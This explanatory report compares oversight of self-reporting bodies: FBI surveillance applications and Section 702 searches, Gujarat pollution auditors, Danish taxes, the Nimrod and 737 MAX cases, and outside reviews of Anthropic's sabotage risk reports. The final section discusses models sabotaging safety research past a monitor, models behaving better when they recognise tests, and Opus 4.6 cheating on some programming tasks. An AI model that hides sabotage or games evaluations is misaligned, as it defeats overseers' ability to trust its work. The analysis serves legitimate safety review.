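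The court asked David Kris, a former head of the National Security Division, to assess the plan as an independent adviser. In a brief filed in January 2020, Kris argued that the plan was not enough, because new forms would do little unless agents felt personally responsible for what they told the court. He wanted to change who signed the applications, expand the accuracy reviews and discipline people who misrepresented facts. Later that month, the government agreed to have field agents swear to applications.

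Judge James Boasberg accepted much of Kris's argument in a March 2020 opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Boasberg doubted that a new request form telling agents to err on the side of disclosure would change much, and asked the FBI to report on whether it did. He also supported regular monitoring, even though it might be expensive, and barred officials facing disciplinary proceedings from working on applications. New applications after 9 March had to come with an attestation of their accuracy. In April, after the auditors' first results, Boasberg wrote that none of the 29 cases had a Woods file that did what it was supposed to do.

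By the summer of 2021, the FBI and the Justice Department had changed most parts of the process, though some old weaknesses remained.

| Weakness | Reform | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The person swearing to the facts did not know the case | Field agents became the usual people to swear to applications in July 2021 | The agent knows the facts best but may also be the most convinced of the target's guilt |
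| A signature was the only trace of a supervisor's review | The FBI added statements for supervisors to affirm | The Inspector General saw no significant change in how supervisors carried out or recorded the review |
| Agents reused or lost files | Each application now needs its own file, normally electronic, which the FBI must keep as long as the case file | An electronic file is easier to find and inspect, but someone still has to inspect it |
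| Offices could prepare for reviews | The National Security Division stopped giving notice of the applications it would check, and headquarters began choosing those that field office lawyers review | Reviewers still see only a sample |
| No one looked for omissions | Agents check the case file before filing, and Justice Department lawyers check a sample afterwards | Reviewers can miss facts held outside the case file |
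| No one was responsible for the whole procedure | The FBI gave an evaluation of it to a new internal audit office | The FBI began folding this office into another division in 2025 |

Having the field agent swear to the application instead of a headquarters manager is an improvement, but it solves only one of the two problems with the old arrangement. A manager unfamiliar with the case could honestly repeat someone else's mistake, while the field agent is much more likely to notice a wrong date or a missing interview. But an agent who has spent a year pursuing a suspect is also more likely to dismiss contrary evidence, so moving the oath to the agent makes independent review more important.

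The supervisor's review changed least. The FBI told the Inspector General that supervisors now had to examine each statement and its supporting document. But the auditors found that the revised policy mainly referred supervisors back to the form, where they had been signing much the same assurance since at least 2011. The auditors kept the recommendation open, and the FBI was still considering how to add independent verification before filing.

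Congress put some of the duties into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The act requires sworn statements to support the facts in an application. The applicant must also certify that the Justice Department knows of all information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application's accuracy or on probable cause.

The sworn statement adds little in practice, since the surveillance statute already required applications to be made under oath. The certification is more useful because it covers omissions. An agent who knowingly withholds an awkward interview can no longer defend the application by arguing that every sentence in it was true. But an agent who has forgotten the interview, or doesn't see why it matters, can sign the certification in good faith, so someone still has to read the case file to catch such omissions.

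### Reviews that look for omissions

Justice Department lawyers began doing completeness reviews in May 2020. They go through the underlying records to check whether the application left out anything that would have weakened the case for surveillance, whereas an accuracy review starts with the application and checks it against the records.

Klein learned from the department that these reviews had covered 95 applications by March 2021. That equals almost a fifth of the 524 orders the court approved in 2020, although some of the reviews may have dealt with applications from earlier years. Each review usually covered several applications. In the six months to late February 2021, for instance, the department carried out eight completeness reviews on 42 applications and nine accuracy reviews on 30.

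Klein regarded this as a significant development and a major investment of time. The lawyers have to understand an investigation well enough to recognise which missing facts matter, and few lawyers have the right training and clearances. Klein thought that reviewing every application was not feasible, and that the department should give priority to US persons and to the most sensitive cases, such as those involving politicians, religious groups or journalists, and check those cases within two or three months. Klein also suggested that an internal "red team" argue against the most sensitive applications, so that agents would face some of the opposition that the secret process lacks.

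Since February 2020, the FBI has also required an agent to check the case file for errors and omissions before an application on a US person goes to the court. The agent has to search beyond that file only if there is good reason to expect relevant information elsewhere. That limit is sensible, but a check this limited might have missed the records of Page's contact with another agency, which only a few people at the FBI knew about.

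No error rate seems to have been published for applications written after the 2021 reforms, so it is impossible to say whether the rate has fallen from 3 per cent. The number of omissions found by the completeness reviews doesn't seem to be public either. The court ordered the Justice Department to send it the results of its reviews twice a year, and the FBI's audit office completed audits of applications' accuracy in March 2024 and their completeness in February 2025. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) mentions both audits but not their findings. The new checks should have helped, but the FBI also thought in 2006 that its new files would make applications accurate.

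### FBI searches under Section 702

The before-and-after evidence is much better for another part of the FBI's surveillance work. Section 702 of the surveillance statute lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order, which also brings in messages from Americans who talk to them. FBI staff may search the stored messages for a name, phone number or e-mail address, but only if specific facts make the search reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. Reviewers can count these searches more easily than errors in a long application, because each search is a separate event that the system normally logs.

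The early record was bad. From about 2016, the National Security Division found a growing number of improper searches, and in 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI responded by issuing guidance, training staff and requiring them to give a reason for any search about an American, though they could pick the reason from a drop-down menu of common ones. Large violations continued. In one case, FBI staff ran searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

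The FBI's reporting was also hard to believe. By law, the FBI needed the court's permission to see the results of certain searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. It had never asked for permission, although the department had reported several violations. When the department then told the court that the FBI had made no searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime in one three-month period, the court replied in 2021 that this "strains credulity".

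In 2021 and 2022 the FBI made more substantial changes, partly on the orders of Justice Department leaders. Its audit office found that 82 per cent of a sample of searches met the legal standard in the year to March 2021, and 96 per cent did in a second sample from July 2021 to March 2022. If the auditors drew both samples at random, chance could not plausibly explain such a large rise. Both percentages cover searches of other surveillance data as well as Section 702 material.

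The National Security Division's own reviews also show a large improvement:

| Period | Reviewer | Searches checked | Share failing the legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI audit office | 2,159 | 18% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI audit office | 558 | 4% |
| 2021 | National Security Division | A sample | About 9.4% |
| 2022 | National Security Division | A sample | 3.1% |
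| April 2024 to April 2025 | National Security Division | About 9,089, all those labelled as concerning Americans | 0.7% |

In the last of these periods, 68 searches failed the legal standard. In 37 of them staff had mistyped the search term, and in 13 they had left off a filter or searched too broadly. Only the remaining 18, or about one in 500 of all searches, lacked a good enough factual reason. Another 59 met the standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had obtained a lawyer's approval.

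### Which controls worked

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI had introduced so many at about the same time. But some of the reforms have a fairly clear connection to the results.

Changing a default setting seems to have had one of the largest effects. The FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so many people searched it without meaning to. In the summer of 2021 the FBI made users opt in instead, which eliminated most of these accidental violations because staff no longer had to remember to exclude the data.

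The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch searches, in which a user runs many names at once on the same grounds. One bad decision about a batch could cause thousands of violations, and batch searches caused tens of thousands between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the rule began to cover all batches, reviewers have found only two searches in batches that failed the legal standard.

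Written reasons for searches about Americans worked once staff could no longer skip them. The court had doubted whether choosing a reason from a menu amounted to stating facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a blank text box in late 2021. Some people then found ways to see the results without filling in the box. One employee did so by falsely labelling a search about an American as one about a foreigner, although the search itself met the legal standard. In 2023 the FBI changed the system so that users had to enter a reason before a search about an American would run.

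A supervisor could sign the old Woods form without opening the file, but with these controls the search system can block a search until the user has completed a required step. A later reviewer can also check the user's written reason. The Section 702 record is therefore encouraging for actions that a computer can log and block. It is weaker evidence about omissions from applications, because software can require an agent to fill in a box but can't easily detect that the agent has left out the most important interview.

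### Reasons to doubt the compliance figures

The 2025 figures are partly self-reports. The Inspector General relied on the National Security Division's decisions about individual searches instead of judging the searches itself. That division is separate from the FBI but belongs to the same department. It has no independent access to the search systems, so it works from logs that the FBI supplies. It has uncovered many violations over the years, so it is clearly willing to find fault, but it can't review searches missing from the logs. The Inspector General found that a filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track.

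The full check of searches about Americans also depends on the FBI labelling them correctly. In 2021 the National Security Division found more than 60,000 labelling errors, and over 90 per cent of them wrongly marked a search about an American as one about a foreigner. Such errors were much rarer by 2024. After RISAA, the division sampled searches marked as concerning foreigners and found that about 0.6 per cent concerned Americans. These mislabelled searches miss the approval and review that the law requires, and they are left out of the 99.3 per cent compliance rate.

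A higher compliance rate can also come with a loss of useful searches, which the rate doesn't measure. The number of FBI searches about Americans fell by more than half in 2023 and continued to fall after RISAA. Some of this was desirable, since many of the old searches were accidental or improper. But several officials worried that staff were now avoiding legitimate searches and could miss a threat. Nobody could count the useful searches that staff had decided not to run. Staff spoke of "FISA jail" for people who broke the rules, although the FBI had found negligence in only six of more than 800 cases by November 2024. Others complained of "audit fatigue" because two offices were checking the same searches.

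The surveillance court found the trend encouraging in 2023 but noted that reviewers had examined only a fraction of all searches, so serious violations might have gone undetected. Reviewers have since checked every search labelled as concerning an American. The Inspector General still declined to conclude that the problems were over, because the FBI had a long history of violations and the review covered only one year after RISAA. Improper searches probably did fall, since two offices found the decline and it followed changes that should have caused it. It is much less certain that the decline will last with less oversight.

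### What happened to the audit office

The FBI created its Office of Internal Auditing in October 2020, after Attorney General William Barr authorised it. Barr wanted an assistant director to lead the office and assigned it to audit surveillance applications and searches regularly. The office seemed to answer the complaint that nobody was responsible for the whole system. In 2021 the FBI told the Inspector General that the office would evaluate the Woods procedure and study how to add independent verification.

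The office was always short of staff, with more than a dozen vacant posts. But it measured the improvement in searches, built tools that let managers see new searches almost as they happened, and began checking every search labelled as concerning an American. It was also auditing compliance with the Woods procedure when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in October 2025.

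In March 2025 the FBI told the staff that it would end the office's separate status, move it into the Inspection Division, whose work includes investigating employee misconduct, and abolish the post of assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief in the Inspection Division took over. In October the new reporting line was in place, although the Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation.

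The auditing duties therefore moved with the staff, but the person in charge now reports to the head of a larger division and has less standing to challenge other senior officials. The Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing all searches about Americans, because the audit staff were too few and did not yet have the expertise to take over. RISAA required these reviews only until 20 April 2026 or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing the searches, whichever came first.

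## Trials and records from other industries that report on themselves

The FBI changed its surveillance rules for everyone at about the same time, so no group of agents stayed under the old rules for comparison. Randomised trials avoid this problem. The most relevant one took place in India, where economists changed how auditors checked factories' pollution, then measured the accuracy of the reports and the pollution itself.

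### How auditors reported when the factory paid them

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits from its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original system, each factory hired its own auditing firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its findings to the factory and the state pollution board. Under the rules, a team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

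Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But factories paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

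To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to some of the factories. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

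The auditors' figures also looked suspiciously alike. They put 73 per cent of factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the particulate limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a measurement. Many of the readings were therefore unsupported, and some of them happened to show factories over the limit as compliant.

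Across all eight pollutants compared, about 56 per cent of the engineers' readings were within the limits, compared with about 84 per cent of those the auditors reported. That gap of 29 percentage points means auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed (0.288 ÷ 0.443 ≈ 0.65).

### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

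1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace the auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
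4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| Near the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| The same, as a share of readings that should have failed | About 65% | About 14% |
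| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

False passes fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors under the new rules still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

The new rules changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked for factories in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two groups and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Each firm had the same staff and equipment in both groups, so the difference came from its incentives.

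A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain than the one for the reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those factories had long histories of violations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

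The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the pollution board. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. It made such threats in under 10 per cent of cases for readings below one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a factory expected the regulator to act on them.

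### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every factory in the treated group got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons give some indication, but neither was randomised, so both are much weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution at the treated factories was falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy-based pay began. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that engineers might check those factories too.

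Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors can easily take a higher fee and not do the work. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their work. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip the sampling.

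The reform did nothing about factories that avoided audits altogether. About 30 per cent of factories filed no report in a given year, although the law threatened them with closure, and the share was similar in both groups. Some of them had closed or were probably exempt. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty factories were staying out of the system, in which case the factories that did report would be cleaner than average.

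The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the trial had proved the obvious, that auditors are more honest when the company they are auditing neither picks nor pays them. The blogger also thought that comparing such a system with a plainly corrupt one made the reform look better than it was. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings, which is a fair criticism of any claim that the idea was new. But the system used for comparison was the law in Gujarat for well over a decade, and in most industries companies still hire their own auditors. It also wasn't obvious how large the effect would be, or that factories would pollute less as a result.

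No one seems to have repeated the trial elsewhere. The closest follow-up is a natural experiment in Italy, which in 2011 stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' finances and began assigning them at random. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that towns under the new system had larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement was largest where the auditor had been most at risk of being too close to the mayor, which fits the explanation from Gujarat. This support is indirect because Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of their audits. The gains were also larger with more expert auditors, which suggests that random assignment could weaken audits if the assigned auditors know less about what they are checking.

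Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's economists belong. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. The rules are somewhat unclear about assignment too, since they list audits that a company itself commissions among an auditor's tasks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that comes from payment, and that almost half the posts at India's state pollution boards are vacant. If the guidelines let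 companies pay their auditors directly, the national system will lack one of the main features of the trial, and the Gujarat results will be a poor guide to how well it works.

The trial is strong evidence that an audit can be corrupted when the factory pays the auditor, and that a different arrangement can largely fix the problem. It is weaker evidence about how long the fix lasts, because two years may be too short for factories to start bribing the engineers who do the back-checks. Pollution is also unusually easy to verify, since a second team can measure the same chimney a week later.

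### Danish taxpayers and income that someone else reports

A factory's auditor has to collect evidence from scratch. Tax offices often have an easier job because they already hold a second record of people's income. In Denmark, employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the tax authority, while people report other income themselves, such as small-business profits.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

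The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite the experiment to support an estimate that people in Denmark may fail to declare more than 40 per cent of the income that only they report. The audits and letters led people to declare more of this income, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

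Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay their taxes in full mainly because they can't cheat. Denmark's reputation for honest taxpayers would seem fully deserved from wages alone, but if an employee understates a salary, a computer can find the mismatch with the figure the tax office already has, so no one needs to judge whether the employee is trustworthy.

Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and letters but not the type of income. People who are willing to cheat may prefer to work for themselves, so part of the difference in evasion could come from who earns each type. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as age and sex did. The employer's record also has to be independent of the worker's to be a useful check. An employer who pays part of a salary in cash and reports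 only the rest helps the worker evade tax, and the two records still match.

The audits also measure only the evasion that auditors could detect. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) explains that random audits are good at finding simple evasion, such as undeclared self-employment income, but can't measure evasion by the very rich, because a random sample includes too few of them and the audits miss the sophisticated methods they use. Using leaked records from offshore finance, the paper found that the richest households in Scandinavia evaded a far larger share of their taxes than random audits had suggested.

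### Harm that never reaches the record

The auditors in Gujarat and Denmark at least had a report to check. A bigger problem in many industries is that nobody files a report. To measure this, researchers need another source that shows how many reports should have been filed.

Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national authority. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this kind of reporting in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, published in 2006. The studies counted side effects by more intensive methods and compared the totals with the number reported. In the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. For serious side effects, the median was still about 85 per cent.

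These percentages don't apply directly to companies that report on themselves. A doctor is usually reporting on someone else's product, often under a voluntary scheme, and may not be sure that the drug caused the symptom. But a doctor also has less to hide than a manufacturer. Evidently, most reports can go missing because people are busy or uncertain, even when no one is trying to hide anything.

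Employers have a clearer interest in reporting few injuries. In the United States, many must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, and the government bases its national statistics on a survey of these logs. Rosenman and colleagues tested these statistics in a 2006 study of Michigan, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* They matched the cases employers had reported against other records, including workers' compensation claims, and found that the national system had missed about 61 per cent of the cases in the combined records.

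Some injuries were probably missing from every list, and the researchers used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many. Suppose an employer's log has 100 injuries, the compensation records have 120, and 60 injuries are in both. The log contains half of the compensation cases (60 of 120). If it also contains half of all injuries, the total is about 200. For Michigan, this method raised the estimated share of missing cases to as much as 68 per cent.

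The calculation assumes that an injury's chance of being in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. In practice, a broken leg is likely to be in both and a sore back in neither, so the true total may be higher. But matching errors, such as those caused by different spellings of a worker's name, can make the log look worse than it is. Compensation schemes can also count cases that the logging rules exclude. The study shows a large gap between the records but not why employers left cases out. Some may have hidden injuries, while others may have misunderstood the rules or not been told about an injury by the worker.

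### The FBI's reports of its own violations

A similar gap appears in another part of the FBI's work. In *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at "assessments". Agents may open these preliminary inquiries without any particular evidence of wrongdoing, provided they have an authorised purpose and use relatively unintrusive methods. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 of them from 2018 to 2024.

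Between audits, the FBI relies on its staff to report their own violations of the rules. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, they reported about 160 substantial violations, or roughly one for every 700 assessments, based on an average of about 18,000 assessments a year.

Justice Department lawyers found many more problems when they themselves reviewed a sample of 988 national security assessments and tips that the FBI had decided not to pursue. About 5 per cent lacked a sufficient authorised purpose, and in about 7 per cent agents had used methods the rules did not allow.

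The first of these rates alone is more than 30 times the self-reported rate, but the two are not strictly comparable. The lawyers' sample included tips as well as assessments and covered only national security matters. Staff reported only substantial violations, and some of the violations the lawyers found may have been minor. But even if only a tenth of the cases without a sufficient purpose were serious enough to report, the rate would be about three times the self-reported rate. The FBI's own compliance officials also compared its audits with its self-reports and concluded that staff were under-reporting.

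The undercount matters more because the FBI uses self-reports to help decide what to audit. If agents report few violations in an area, it looks safe and may not be audited, so unreported violations there can stay hidden. The FBI told GAO that it also considers other information, but it couldn't document how that information affected its decisions about assessments.

Justice Department lawyers fully audit each field office only about once every four years, and the FBI did not share their findings with other offices. In 2023, eight of the 15 offices that the lawyers reviewed received the same recommendation about authorised purposes. The other 40 offices could have checked for the same mistake but were not told about it. GAO recommended that the FBI share such findings and look for better ways to detect violations than self-reporting, and the FBI agreed.

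### The Nimrod safety case

Counting missing or false reports doesn't show whether the reasoning in a report is sound. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a hot air pipe, a danger built into the aircraft decades earlier.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to identify this kind of hazard. The government later appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate the accident. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

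The main problem was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. An engineer who believes this has little reason to trace each fuel pipe and ask what would happen if it leaked. The long record of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because an accident that needs a rare combination of faults can take decades to happen.

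The project had several of the usual safeguards, including an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off work it had not properly examined. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and he found that it gave its customer the misleading impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team did not read the work closely enough to notice.

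Haddon-Cave described the safety case as riddled with mistakes, so a line-by-line check would have found plenty. But counting them wouldn't have shown which one could bring down an aircraft, and correcting the text wouldn't have supplied the missing investigation. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers rather than try to prove there were none.

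### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and the pilots could not recover.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft with a lot of help from Boeing. US law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Delegation makes sense because the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's staff know the design best.

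Boeing's early description of MCAS became inaccurate when the company changed the program to move the aircraft's tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and to operate at lower speeds. In 2020, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known.

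Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots reacting to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Democratic staff of the House transportation committee found in their 2020 report on the aircraft that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and none told the agency. They also cited an internal survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure from the company.

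It is harder to say how much of this was deliberate. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. The failure also came from the flawed assumption and the poor communication between offices, which extended well beyond the two pilots.

The Nimrod and 737 MAX cases can't show how often such failures happen. Investigators studied these aircraft because people died, and the FAA also delegated work on many other airliners that have flown safely for decades. Warnings that seem obvious after a crash may also have been hard to pick out before it. But the investigators could read internal e-mails and test records, so they could trace how a fact or a doubt failed to reach the overseer, which large surveys of under-reporting rarely show in such detail.

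Congress kept the delegation system after the crashes but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS and about significant changes to them, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work, although Boeing still pays them.

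## How developers' safety documents have held up when outsiders checked them

Crash investigators could read Boeing's internal e-mails and test records, but no outsider is known to have had that much access to a frontier developer's safety work. Since 2025, though, some developers have shown unpublished material to outside reviewers, and critics have compared the companies' public documents with their promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also corrected one of its own published reports.

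### How one wrong fact spreads through a safety case

Suppose a developer wants its new model to write code for the company's safety research. The danger is that the model could plant a flaw in the code without anyone noticing. A very short safety case might run as follows:

- Claim: if the model tried to sabotage the research, it would almost certainly fail or get caught.
- Argument: sabotage takes long, careful work that the model usually gets wrong, and a monitoring program would notice most of the attempts that worked.
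- Evidence: in tests, the model completed 5 per cent of the sabotage tasks that the testers gave it, and the monitor missed 10 per cent of those.

On these figures, one attempt in 200 would succeed unnoticed (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005).

Now suppose the testers used a version of the model from six weeks before the release. The released version completes 40 per cent of the tasks and, because it also conceals its actions better, gets 30 per cent of those past the monitor. About one attempt in eight would succeed unnoticed (0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12), which is 24 times the rate implied by the tests. A reviewer who counted errors would record only one, the statement about which version the developer had tested, even though both test results, and therefore the argument and the claim, depend on it.

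The released version might also have scored the same as the old one, in which case the mistake did no harm. Nobody can tell without rerunning the tests, so for now the claim is unsupported but not shown to be false.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, makes four general claims, for instance that Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous goals, and uses them to argue that eight routes to a catastrophe are unlikely. The arguments about several routes depend on the same evidence, an "alignment assessment" that tests whether the model pursues goals Anthropic did not intend. Outside reviewers doubted that this assessment was sensitive enough, which weakened the case that three of the routes are unlikely: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning of later models' training data, and interference with decisions in major governments.

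### What METR saw and what it disputed

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and one section of a broader risk report. It agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but found problems in how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on.

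One item on the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions, but if they also penalise bad intentions there during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic might not have found it if METR had accepted the checklist without asking for details.

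METR couldn't check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to test whether their accounts matched, but could interview only one. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it considered those estimates material to its assessment.

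An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version, written after Anthropic had revised the report, listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The public therefore saw a better report than Anthropic's first draft.

METR saw all five redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated 15 claims and found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind eight, but rated the information as sufficient for every claim where that rating applied. The reviewers' main objection was that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which could make the alignment assessment too reassuring. They knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 had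 cheated in more than a tenth of its runs on one set of long programming tasks.

These ratings suggest that the report's reasoning was weaker than its facts, but METR was much better placed to judge the reasoning. It could find gaps in an argument by reading it, whereas for most of the facts it relied on what Anthropic provided. It dropped three of its objections because of private answers that readers can't see.

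Anthropic also told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention had methodological flaws. The model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, so bias in Anthropic's favour can't explain it. The disclosure left METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

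METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A regulator judging the report before release would not have had this evidence.

### A survey of 16 employees

The best-documented factual error in these reports concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but the model had become too good for most of the company's tests of this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

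Three of the 16 people answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It mentioned the follow-up in the system card but gave only the final count in the sabotage report. In its March review, METR called this a slight overstatement and wrote that all five had changed their answers.

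While METR was preparing its next review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes in an appendix that the statement about the 16 participants was "not accurate", because 15 had said the chance was below 50 per cent and one had given no direct answer. Despite its unusual access, METR had repeated the mistake in one review before correcting it in the next.

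The survey's design matters more than the missing answer. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 15 people would have ticked the same box even if they had thought the chance was 40 per cent. Staff could also tell from Anthropic's title for the survey that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which METR thought might make them somewhat more likely to give reassuring answers.

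Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. They may well have misunderstood the question, but if any of the other 11 had misunderstood it too, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

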